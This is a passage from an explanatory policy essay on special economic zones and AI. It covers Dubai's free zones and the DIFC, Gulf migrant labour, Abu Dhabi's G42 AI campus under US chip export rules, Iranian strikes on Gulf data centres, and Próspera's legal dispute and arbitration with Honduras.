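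The available evidence suggests that the DIFC is mainly a legal domicile for AI businesses, but it also aims to be a deployment site. In 2026 it announced a plan to become the first "AI-native" financial centre, which it expects to generate $3.5 billion in economic value and 25,000 jobs. Middle East AI News' *DIFC set to become the world's first AI-native financial centre* reports that the centre already uses AI for client compliance and relationship management, and plans service robots and autonomous transport across much of the district by 2030. The plan also includes rules for AI agents and robots that would be "not limited to human controlled activity". A larger AI campus is to follow in the Zabeel District, the centre's $27 billion expansion. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches landmark AED100 billion expansion of DIFC* gives the campus and an innovation hub a combined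 area of over a million square feet.

### Why the ruler keeps the bargain

Romer wanted a foreign guarantor because investors doubted that a host state would keep its promises. Dubai has no such guarantor, yet its oldest free zone has lasted more than forty years. The most likely reason is that the ruler who grants a zone its autonomy also controls, personally or through the government, many of the companies that profit from it. The government owns DP World, the port operator that runs Jebel Ali, and the ruler's investment company, Dubai Holding, has controlled the developer of Dubai Internet City. If the ruler broke promises to investors, rents and land values would fall, and the ruler would bear much of the loss.

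Dubai has also formally exempted companies in several zones outside the DIFC from all taxes for 50 years and promised not to nationalise their funds, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law creating Dubai Integrated Economic Zones Authority*. The ruler can renew this stability guarantee, but an emirate cannot bind the federal government. When the UAE introduced a 9 percent corporate tax in 2023, free-zone companies kept a zero rate only on income that met federal conditions.

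The debt crisis of 2009 tested the arrangement when Dubai World, a state-owned conglomerate, could not pay its creditors on time. The ruler set up a special tribunal of DIFC judges to hear claims against the company. This was a costly way to reassure foreign lenders, which made it fairly convincing. In 2021, however, the ruler abolished the DIFC's arbitration institute by decree and moved its work to another Dubai body, with almost no warning to the lawyers who had written the institute into contracts. Existing agreements to arbitrate stayed valid, which limited the damage. Still, the ruler can protect or remove the zone's institutions, and no legislature or outside power can stop him.

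Dubai is hard to copy because a parliament that grants a zone autonomy doesn't own the zone's land, and its members may gain more votes by attacking the zone than by defending it. AI could strengthen the ruler's interest in keeping the bargain with Dubai's zones, because a richer zone pays more rent. It could also give the ruler a reason to ask for a larger share, particularly from firms that have already built something in Dubai they cannot easily move.

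### Migrant labour and political rights

About nine in ten people in Dubai are foreigners. Most need a sponsor to live there, and for ordinary workers the sponsor is usually the employer. This system, known as *kafala*, gives employers great power over people who have often borrowed money to come. Human rights groups have documented unpaid wages, confiscated passports, illegal recruitment fees and dangerous work in the heat. Workers cannot form independent unions or legally strike.

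The zones' better institutions do little for most of the people who build and clean their towers. A banker in the DIFC who loses a bonus can go to the centre's own courts, but builders and cleaners often work for contractors based outside the centre, in which case federal labour law and the ordinary courts apply to them. Critics see it as part of the design that investors get excellent law while these workers get weaker protection.

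Residents have almost no political means of changing how Dubai is governed. Foreigners cannot vote, political parties are illegal, and even citizens elect only half of an advisory federal council. The preamble to the UAE's constitution, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)* (1971), includes a democratic regime among its aims, but Dubai's ruler still makes the emirate's laws by decree.

Defenders reply that people choose to come, and that many return or bring relatives. A South Asian construction worker may earn several times what the same work pays at home, and the money supports a family there. Demand is large, and Sky News Arabia's *أكثر من مليون إقامة جديدة في النصف الأول من 2026* (2026) reports more than a million new residence permits in the first half of 2026. The government has also introduced electronic monitoring of wage payments and a labour law, in force since 2022, that bans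 employers from keeping passports and makes it easier to change jobs.

The reply is a strong argument against closing Dubai to migrants, since most of them would be poorer without it, but a much weaker defence of the conditions there. Workers don't agree to lose their passports or go unpaid just by choosing to come, and those with recruitment debts cannot easily leave. The freedom to go elsewhere protects people with savings and rare skills far better, and the UAE gives many of them ten-year "golden" visas that don't depend on an employer.

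Automation would make this difference more important. A citizen who loses a job to a machine can stay, vote and demand a share of the gains, but a foreign clerk or driver in Dubai who loses a job to AI usually loses the right to live there within months. The cost of unemployment then falls on places like Kerala or Manila. Dubai could therefore automate faster than most democracies with less resistance at home, while the families who had lived on those wages would have no say.

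## Abu Dhabi's AI campus and American control of its chips

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and main oil producer, is building what would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. Dubai's free zones offer AI companies a legal base with separate courts, while the campus offers buildings, electricity and chips. The chips are American, and the US government keeps a list that determines who in the country can import them without a licence.

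### The campus and its first gigawatt

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the plan in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus was to have five gigawatts of data-centre capacity on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it and run it with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, Sheikh Mohamed's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, so the ruling family has a direct stake in the campus, much as Dubai's ruler has in that emirate's free zones.

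The two governments reserved the computing power for American "hyperscalers" (the few companies that run very large cloud services) and other cloud providers that the governments approve. These companies could serve customers within 3,200 kilometres of Abu Dhabi, an area with nearly half the world's population. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* predicted that Microsoft would be the first to get the new chips. Microsoft is G42's biggest customer, has invested $1.5 billion in the company and has a seat on its board.

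The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). By December 2025 the site had cranes and rows of long, low buildings, according to Al Attar's AFP report *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy* (2025). The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips.

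G42 told Maccioni of Reuters in October 2025 that the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the whole campus, should come online in 2026. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a newswire release from 17 November, still described that capacity as due that year. As of early December, neither G42 nor its partners appear to have announced that any of it was running.

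### Five gigawatts on the Emirati grid

A site that draws five gigawatts all year uses 5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours, or about 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). The government website u.ae lists the UAE's record peak demand as 33.7 gigawatts, on 4 August 2026, and its generating capacity as about 48.3 gigawatts. Wood Mackenzie's *Digital load, clean grid* projected national demand of around 173 TWh in 2025. The shares below are calculated from these figures and are upper limits, because they assume that the data centres always run at full power.

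| Part of the campus | Share of peak demand | Share of generating capacity | Share of yearly electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | 15% | 10% | 25% |

The campus takes a larger share of the yearly total than of the peak because a data centre draws about the same power all year, while air conditioning makes the rest of the country's demand much higher in summer. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, also estimates a quarter of current demand. Even if the data centres averaged 80 percent of full power, they would use about a fifth.

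The UAE's data centres used about 3 TWh in 2025, roughly 2 percent of the country's electricity, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). The full campus could use almost 15 times as much. Wood Mackenzie forecast that the whole industry would use a little over 6 TWh in 2030, but Stargate UAE alone would use 8.8 TWh a year at full power. Wood Mackenzie must therefore have assumed that the cluster would grow slowly or run well below full power.

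The UAE could probably power the campus, though not quickly. It has 14.6 gigawatts more generating capacity than it needed at peak demand in 2026, but some plants are always under repair and solar panels produce nothing at night. Since 2013 it has added about 21 gigawatts, or 1.6 gigawatts a year, so the campus would use about three years of growth at that rate. The energy minister told The National (*UAE calls for more sustainable energy solutions*, 2025) that power demand from data centres was "overwhelming", even for the UAE.

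One new source of power is a one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra, which developers are building at an accelerated pace to serve data centres. Chambers reports that the plant has a 24-year contract with EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity. The campus's first chips will be obsolete long before that contract ends. If the tenants leave or Washington cuts off new chips, EWEC will presumably still have to pay for the plant.

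### Who needs a licence for the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced AI chips. Its rules require a licence to export them anywhere in the world, but BIS has enforced this only for certain groups of countries, and for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and some other places. Until July 2026 the UAE was in one of those groups, D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, so exporters needed a licence before shipping chips there.

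BIS changed this on 10 July 2026 with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, which has much easier access to American technology. That move alone would have ended the enforced licence requirement for chips, so BIS kept the requirement by naming the UAE in the chip controls, then exempted a list of approved recipients. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. As the National Law Review points out, many press reports wrongly described the change as the end of licensing.

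| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the easier rules | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
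| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The "other sensitive goods" include some military items, satellites and equipment for nuclear power. A company applies to BIS to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Approved companies are still subject to separate American bans on certain uses and users.

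The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the department's reasons: the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war against Iran, and its promise to keep American technology out of the wrong hands. The UAE also recommitted to matching its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure.

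BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, as American export-control law allows, and it took effect four days before its official publication. A later administration could presumably reverse it as quickly. Anyone financing a data centre therefore has little assurance that the rule will last, and the UAE cannot offer a stability guarantee for American rules.

### G42's deadline to become American

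BIS approved G42 and Core42 for less than nine months. Under a note to the list, their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. If they do not "become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply again. Even if they do, BIS still has to extend the approval.

The rule does not define "US company". Elsewhere it classifies companies mainly by where they are headquartered, which suggests that G42 might satisfy it by moving its headquarters, but BIS could well ask for more. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. By September the company was in preliminary talks about an American majority owner, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). It was also considering setting up a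 new company in the United States, and had made no final decision.

An American majority owner could choose the board, decide which customers to serve and take most of the profits, but a new American company might change little in practice if Sheikh Tahnoun still controlled it. Washington has not yet said which option it would accept, which gives it bargaining power until the deadline.

Missing the deadline would probably hurt G42 more than the campus. The eight American companies' places on the list don't expire, and the rule allows an unlisted buyer or middleman as long as the final recipient and all end users are listed. G42 could therefore keep putting up buildings for OpenAI or Microsoft, which would receive and use the chips themselves. But unless BIS approved it again, Core42, which rents out its own computing power, would need a licence for every new shipment, and G42's business would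 shift from AI towards property.

Foreign ownership has an unusual role in Abu Dhabi. The US government is asking the emirate's most important AI company to become foreign-owned so that the company can keep buying the chips it needs. Dubai, by contrast, let foreigners own whole companies in Jebel Ali to attract them there.

Refusing export permission works slowly, however, because an expired approval stops new deliveries but does not remove or switch off the chips already in Abu Dhabi. A long refusal would still be serious, since those chips would lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appeared elsewhere. It would also hurt the United States if it extended to the American tenants, who are counting on the campus for capacity that they would otherwise have to build at home. The expiry date puts pressure on G42 alone, which does the United States much less harm.

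### Could China use the computing power?

Critics of the July decision worry mainly about China. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that G42 was still using Huawei equipment in its data centres two years earlier, and that its investment arm owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. From 2024 G42 removed the Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese holdings. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported on a 2022 American intelligence assessment alleging that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the accusation "false and defamatory".

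The campus could eventually hold 2.5 million AI processors, by Mattone's account, and the new rule has no public limit on how many G42 may buy. China might benefit if someone moved chips out of the UAE, or if a Chinese company rented them over the internet, perhaps through a front company in another country.

Large-scale smuggling from the campus seems the less likely of the two. The chips, many of them for American tenants, sit in heavy racks in a few guarded buildings, where an inspector can count them. Renting is harder to detect because the chips stay in the building. To detect it, an operator would have to know who is behind each customer account and roughly what the customer is doing. The July rule mostly controls who receives the hardware and contains no detailed requirements for checking cloud customers.

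Officials say they have safeguards for both cases. In 2025 the two governments promised stricter "know-your-customer" checks on anyone using the campus, and measures against diversion. BIS keeps an export-control officer in the UAE, works with the local authorities on suspicious trade, and approves recipients by name. *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese) reports that the UAE's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, described the July decision as recognition of the country's export controls. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the decision would strengthen AI security and dismissed some of the commentary as "inaccurate".

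There is also a strategic argument for selling the chips, because if the United States refused, the UAE could turn back to Huawei and Washington would lose its influence over what the Emirates build. The deal has already got G42 to remove Chinese equipment, which is a gain for American policy. But the argument depends on the customer checks working, and outsiders cannot test them because neither government has published any audit results. A public count of the chips and regular outside checks on who rents them would answer the critics better than general assurances.

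Some critics also doubt that Washington made the decision on security grounds. Entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump took office in 2025, according to Mattone. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later used the company's dollar-linked currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the July decision "corrupt" and asked the Commerce Secretary to testify about it. None of this proves that the payments led to the decision, but it makes the permission more fragile, because the president's opponents now have a reason to revoke it that has little to do with G42's conduct.

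### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and in early March its drones directly hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed close to a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to company statements in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

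Cloud companies protect against accidents by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres with their own power supply. If one burns down, customers who keep copies in another can carry on. The system was designed for fires and power cuts, which rarely affect several sites at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several. AWS had three zones in the UAE. In September it announced that it could not recover data held only in one of them and was still working to restore the other two. In Bahrain, the first strike disrupted one zone, and a second zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS has given up on recovering data stored only in that region.

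AWS said most customers had already moved their work elsewhere by then, often by restoring backups. But Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline after six months. An AI campus's work would be harder to move. A bank can restore its records on rented servers in Europe within days or weeks, but if a drone destroys thousands of scarce chips, their owner has to buy new ones and find another building with enough power.

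Iran has also threatened the campus directly. In April its armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site of Stargate UAE. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. The location had not been public before.

According to Reuters' sources, the UAE will probably spread the later parts of the campus across the country instead of building all five gigawatts in one place. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north. The first gigawatt is still planned for the current site, with some extra protection. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42 said work was progressing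 as planned.

Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder to disable everything in one attack, but would require more substations, cables and guards. It would also make it harder to train a single large model, which is easiest when the chips are close together. Answering users' questions is easy to divide among sites, and the governments designed the campus largely to serve customers across the region, so dispersal may not hamper its work very much.

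The war has not stopped investment so far. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (Al Eqtisadiah, 2026) reports that state-backed companies kept building in Abu Dhabi after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting, but warns of higher costs. In November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that Gulf funds were discussing taking a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But these are mostly governments and companies that had already committed themselves. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. The damage is more likely to come from private investors quietly deciding not to start projects.

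The UAE's ties to Washington have both helped the campus and put it at risk. BIS gave the UAE's help in the war as a reason for easing the chip rules, but Iran attacked the UAE because it hosts American forces.

### A compute site under two governments

The campus is a compute site, and its most important special rules are American export controls. Its backers are not offering a new company law or separate courts. Even the American permission covers named organisations rather than a piece of land, so the UAE could probably spread the data centres around the country without losing it.

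The Emirati government and the ruling family control the campus's land, electricity, air defences and, for now, its builder. The American government controls the supply of new chips and has jurisdiction over the main tenants. Either government could stop the campus from growing but could not easily run it alone. Residents have little influence over either government. The American role is to protect American technology, whereas Romer wanted a foreign guarantor to protect residents.

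Few people will work at the campus once it is built. Data centres need technicians, guards and cooling engineers, but far fewer than the millions of assembly workers who came to Shenzhen. Most of the economic gain will go to the companies that own the chips and to customers who may be anywhere within 3,200 kilometres. The Emirates will get rent, electricity sales and profits from G42, though those profits would shrink if an American company bought a majority of G42.

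The UAE may still want the campus for domestic use. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. But a lack of capacity rarely prevents a ministry or a hospital from using AI. A clinic in Sharjah can already use a model that runs in Virginia, and chips in Abu Dhabi will not help it if its records are still on paper. Local data centres matter more when answers have to arrive very quickly, or when the government wants to keep military or medical data in the country.

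Wider use of AI in the Emirates will therefore depend mostly on separate decisions, such as OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi, which cover energy companies, public services and investment. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). If that plan succeeds, much of the computing power will serve people abroad, and the country could earn a good deal from AI without using much more of it than its neighbours.

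## Próspera and its dispute with Honduras

Próspera is a privately developed zone on Roatán, an island off the north coast of Honduras. Its developer, the American company Honduras Próspera Inc., had a charter, a 50-year promise of stable rules and the support of the government that approved the project. Then voters elected a government that opposed the project. Congress repealed the law that allowed the zone in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared it void in 2024. Próspera is still operating, and the company and two affiliates are suing Honduras for $1.63 billion.

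### The first law and the judges who rejected it

In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow Special Development Regions (REDs, from the Spanish initials), based on Romer's charter city proposal. Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to *Honduras* (2026), a history of the zones by Tercera Información, a Spanish news site that opposes them. A lawyers' association also accused President Porfirio Lobo, Congress head Juan Orlando Hernández and 126 other members of Congress of treason.

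Romer expected to serve on a commission that would keep the project transparent, but resigned in September 2012 after the government signed an agreement with a private developer without telling the commission. The next month the Supreme Court struck down the RED law for violating national sovereignty and the constitutional form of government.

Congress responded in December by dismissing four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, all of whom had opposed the law. In January 2013 it amended the constitution again, and eight months later it passed the ZEDE law, which Tercera Información describes as essentially the same scheme. The Supreme Court, with the four judges replaced, upheld the ZEDE law in 2014.

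The investors can argue that the country's highest court had approved the law years before they built anything, and Honduras can answer that everyone knew how Congress had changed the court. Hernández became president in 2014 and was the zones' most important political supporter for eight years. An American court later sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Many Hondurans still associate the zones with him.

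### Votes, rules and insurance

Honduras Próspera applied for a zone in 2017, and the government certified it that December. The next year a national committee called CAMP approved the zone's charter and appointed its first technical secretary, according to the *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the company's main written argument in the arbitration. The technical secretary, who must be Honduran, runs the zone's administration. Jorge Colindres now has the job. CAMP was supposed to supervise all the ZEDEs on the nation's behalf, but Tercera Información reports that the executive filled it with people Hernández trusted.

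A nine-member council makes the zone's rules. Residents and landowners elect five members, the company appoints four, and decisions need six votes. The company's appointees can therefore block any proposal by voting together, and they need only two elected members to pass one. People who move in sign a contract accepting these arrangements, which is the basis for the claim that Próspera governs by consent.

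Businesses in regulated industries, such as medicine, finance and construction, can choose which rules they follow. A clinic, for example, may adopt the medical regulations of a country on an approved list, propose its own rules to the council, or operate under the zone's common law, which imposes few requirements in advance but makes the clinic pay for harm it causes. The clinic must carry liability insurance whichever option it chooses.

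The insurer does part of a regulator's work, because it can charge a careless clinic more or refuse to cover it. This works best for familiar risks. An insurer knows roughly how often surgeons make mistakes, but has very little data on an AI system that diagnoses patients without a doctor. It might refuse to cover a safe system, or charge too little for a dangerous one. Victims also may not recover all their losses if the harm exceeds the policy's limit and the company has few assets.

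Civil and commercial disputes normally go to private arbitration at the Próspera Arbitration Center, a company registered in Texas, while Honduran criminal law still applies. In June 2021 the Supreme Court set up a special common-law jurisdiction for the ZEDEs, but Congress repealed the ZEDE law ten months later. The arbitration center belongs to the same corporate group as the developer and is one of the three companies suing Honduras. This is an obvious conflict of interest when a resident has a dispute with the developer, even if the individual arbitrators are fair. The DIFC's courts belong to a state, though they aren't fully independent of Dubai's ruler either.

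### Low taxes and Honduras's share

Próspera's tax rates are far below those in the rest of the country.

| Tax | Próspera | Rest of Honduras |
|---|---|---|
| Business income | 1% of revenue | Usually 25% of profit |
| Personal income | 5% of income | Up to 25% of income |
| Sales | 2.5% | Usually 15% |

The zone also taxes land. Its charter caps total taxes at 7.5 percent of the zone's economic output, and the ZEDE law assigned 12 percent of a zone's tax revenue to the Honduran state. Honduras could therefore receive at most 0.9 percent of what Próspera produces.

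An AI company in Próspera with $100 million in revenue and $40 million in profit would pay $1 million in business tax, of which Honduras would receive $120,000. At the ordinary rate, the same company would pay Honduras about $10 million.

Supporters would reply that the company would never have come to Honduras at the ordinary rate, so the country gains $120,000 and loses nothing. This is true of a foreign firm that moves its work to Roatán, but Honduras loses tax revenue when a Honduran firm moves there from the mainland to cut its taxes. Honduras would also gain from wages and local purchases, but a firm made up mostly of AI agents would hire few Hondurans, so most of what the country could expect from it would be subject to the 0.9 percent limit. The terms therefore seem poor for a host state that expects a zone to automate.

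### A promise for twelve presidential terms

Honduras Próspera says that Honduras guaranteed its rules for 50 years. The company bases this claim on several overlapping promises, including the zone's charter and a separate contract with the state, the Agreement for Legal Stability and Investor Protection. The government signed the contract in March 2021 and amended it on 18 November, ten days before the election that brought Xiomara Castro to power. Castro had campaigned on repealing the ZEDE law.

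Another part of the company's argument depends on a treaty in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of legal stability. Honduras also belongs to CAFTA-DR, a free-trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Its "most-favoured-nation" clause requires Honduras to treat American investors at least as well as investors from other countries. The company concludes that it is owed the same 50 years. Arbitrators in other cases have disagreed about how far such clauses let an investor claim rights from another treaty, so this argument is less secure than the one based on the signed contract.

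Dubai's 50-year promises come from a ruler who expects to stay in power, but the Honduran government that signed the last amendment was about to lose an election. Investors need such a promise most when the next government is likely to oppose the project, but that is also when that government has the best reason to say its predecessor had no right to make it.

### From repeal to arbitration

In April 2022, three months after Castro took office, Congress repealed the ZEDE law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but this change required a second vote in a later session, which Congress never held. According to the company, the government then refused to say whether it would respect existing zones' right to stability.

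On 20 December 2022, Honduras Próspera and its affiliates requested arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Three arbitrators hear such a case, and a state that loses has to pay. Honduras Próspera said the request relied on both CAFTA-DR and the stability contract.

The case moved slowly. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) shows that the tribunal was not complete until January 2024. ICSID's secretary-general chose two of its members and the companies chose the third. Honduras then tried to disqualify a member of the tribunal. The attempt failed but stopped the proceedings for almost six months.

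Castro meanwhile decided to withdraw Honduras from ICSID. The Intercept (2024) reported that a group of prominent economists applauded the decision, which Castro defended as a matter of sovereignty. The withdrawal took effect in August 2024 but did not end Próspera's case, because a state cannot withdraw its consent to arbitration once an investor has accepted it. It may also have led some investors to file claims sooner. The Transnational Institute (2024), a research group critical of these tribunals, counted 14 claims against Honduras in 2023 and 2024, four of them in August 2024.

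Honduras next argued that the companies should have gone to its own courts first. This was once the usual rule in international law, but the ICSID convention removed the requirement unless a state insists on it. According to the tribunal's decision, only Israel, Costa Rica and Guatemala had ever notified ICSID of such a condition, and a leading commentary found that no such objection had succeeded up to 2022. The tribunal rejected Honduras's objection in February 2025.

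While that argument was under way, the Supreme Court ruled on 20 September 2024 that the whole ZEDE system was unconstitutional. It applied the ruling retroactively, as though the law had never been valid. This went further than the 2022 repeal, which had ended the law but left open whether existing zones kept the rights they had acquired under it. Honduras can now argue that nobody acquired any rights under the law.

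That argument is much stronger in a Honduran court than before an international tribunal. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its courts do and cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. The company also criticizes the ruling, saying that Castro's government had packed the court and that the judges ignored proper procedure. Opponents of the zones made a similar complaint about the 2012 dismissals.

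The companies filed their full case on 15 October 2025. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to rule on its jurisdiction in a separate stage before hearing the main arguments. States often want a separate stage because it can let them win early without defending their conduct. In May, ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026) invited outsiders to apply by 22 July for permission to submit their own arguments. The tribunal had turned down three earlier applications, at least for the time being. People who live near the zone aren't parties to the case, so such a submission is about the only way they can address the arbitrators directly.

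### Why the claim is both $10.8 billion and $1.6 billion

When the case began, the companies estimated their losses at about $10.8 billion, almost 30 percent of Honduras's annual GDP. Their October 2025 memorial replaced this estimate with a detailed calculation of $1.63 billion, according to Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026). Many accounts still repeat the old figure, including the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026).

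Even $1.63 billion is about 4 percent of Honduras's yearly output, or roughly $150 per person. It is also many times what the companies appear to have spent. Consultants at Berkeley Research Group estimated the damage by comparing the profits Próspera might have earned without the repeal with what the project is worth now. They then discounted the future profits, because money that may arrive in 30 years is worth less than money today.

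The result depends heavily on the discount rate. A project that earned $100 million a year for 50 years would be worth about $990 million today at 10 percent and $500 million at 20 percent. Honduras can argue for a high rate because the project was risky. It can also point out that Próspera was too new to have a record of profits. Tribunals have often refused to award projected profits to young businesses and have awarded only what the investor spent. If the companies win, the award could therefore be far below $1.63 billion.

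The companies' first request is restitution, meaning that Honduras would restore the legal position they had before. They are also asking for money. According to Mealey's, they also say they "would much prefer a constructive dialogue".

### A friendlier government and a criminal complaint

Nasry Asfura, a conservative from the National Party, the party of Lobo and Hernández, became president in January 2026. He signed the ICSID convention on 6 March. ICSID (2026) quoted the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, as saying, "Investment follows trust." LatinNews' *Honduras rejoins WB investment dispute panel* (2026) says the new government had promised to rejoin. IISD reports that civil society and Indigenous groups objected because they think the system puts foreign capital ahead of collective rights and control over land.

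Honduras completed its ratification of the ICSID Convention on 17 July, and the convention took effect for the country on 16 August (ICSID, 2026). Próspera's case did not depend on Honduras rejoining, because it began before Honduras left, but rejoining makes it easier for other investors to bring new claims.

Also on 17 July, the economic development minister, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) says that the agreement recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors, and argues that Próspera will now represent the whole country in economic matters. That is probably an overstatement, because an intermediary can introduce investors without having power to bind the state. It is still remarkable for a minister to sign such an agreement with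 an official of a zone that the Supreme Court says never legally existed.

A minister's signature cannot restore a law that Congress repealed and the court annulled, but it could help the companies in the arbitration as evidence that Honduras still deals with Próspera when doing so is useful. Honduras could reply that promoting investment together has no bearing on whether the zone's powers are valid.

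Two months later, another part of the state accused Colindres of treason. On 21 September the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, confirmed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions against Colindres and Alberto Hernández Franks, whom Próspera had sworn in as its "civil prosecutor". Aspra argues that no appointment under the zones' rules is valid because the zones were unconstitutional from the start (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). The public prosecutor's office, which is separate from Aspra's, must decide whether to bring charges.

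Aspra had at first considered talks with Próspera, according to Lopez (2026), *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. One likely reason for the change is that Aspra's office also defends Honduras in the arbitration. If the office had ignored the appointment of a prosecutor, the companies could have argued that even the state's lawyers accepted the zone's authority.

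The next day, Próspera proposed talks that would include Aspra's office and other public and private bodies, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Gabriela Castellanos, director of the National Anti-Corruption Council, a Honduran watchdog, had also called for talks a few days earlier, but on the basis of the court's ruling. Ortega (2026) reports in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* that she called the ruling a starting point that left some matters unresolved.

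As of early December 2026, the arbitrators do not appear to have made an award. They were due to visit Roatán and the mainland city of La Ceiba in October to see what the companies had built. Próspera continues to operate without a valid Honduran law authorising it. Asfura's government seems to want the investment, the attorney general wants to preserve the legal defence, and neither has tried to shut the zone by force. A settlement looks possible, but a deal that restored the zone's old powers would conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling, and the next government might cancel it.

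### Promises against sovereignty

The investors' best argument is that Honduras invited them. Its officials advertised the zones abroad, its highest court approved them, and its government promised by contract that the rules would last. The company then bought land, put up buildings and persuaded other businesses to come. If a state can cancel such promises after an election without paying compensation, companies will avoid poor countries or demand much higher profits to invest there. In this view, Honduras has worsened the credibility problem that Romer's guarantor was meant to solve.

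Opponents answer that a government has no right to sell some powers. Pineda calls Próspera an enclave inside an already weakened state and objects to private companies having courts and powers that compete with Honduras's own. Voters elected Castro partly to end the zones. If a president can make a law that later voters cannot change for 50 years, elections matter much less, and people born after the government signed the contract would have to live with it.

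Honduras can have the right to end the zone and still owe compensation for breaking a contract, just as it can take land for a road and pay the owner. It is reasonable to ask Honduras to repay money that investors spent in good faith. The demand for 50 years of expected profits is harder to defend, because the investors knew that the court had rejected the first version of the law and that the politicians behind the second were deeply controversial. They took a political risk in return for very favourable terms, so it is fair for them to bear part of the loss.

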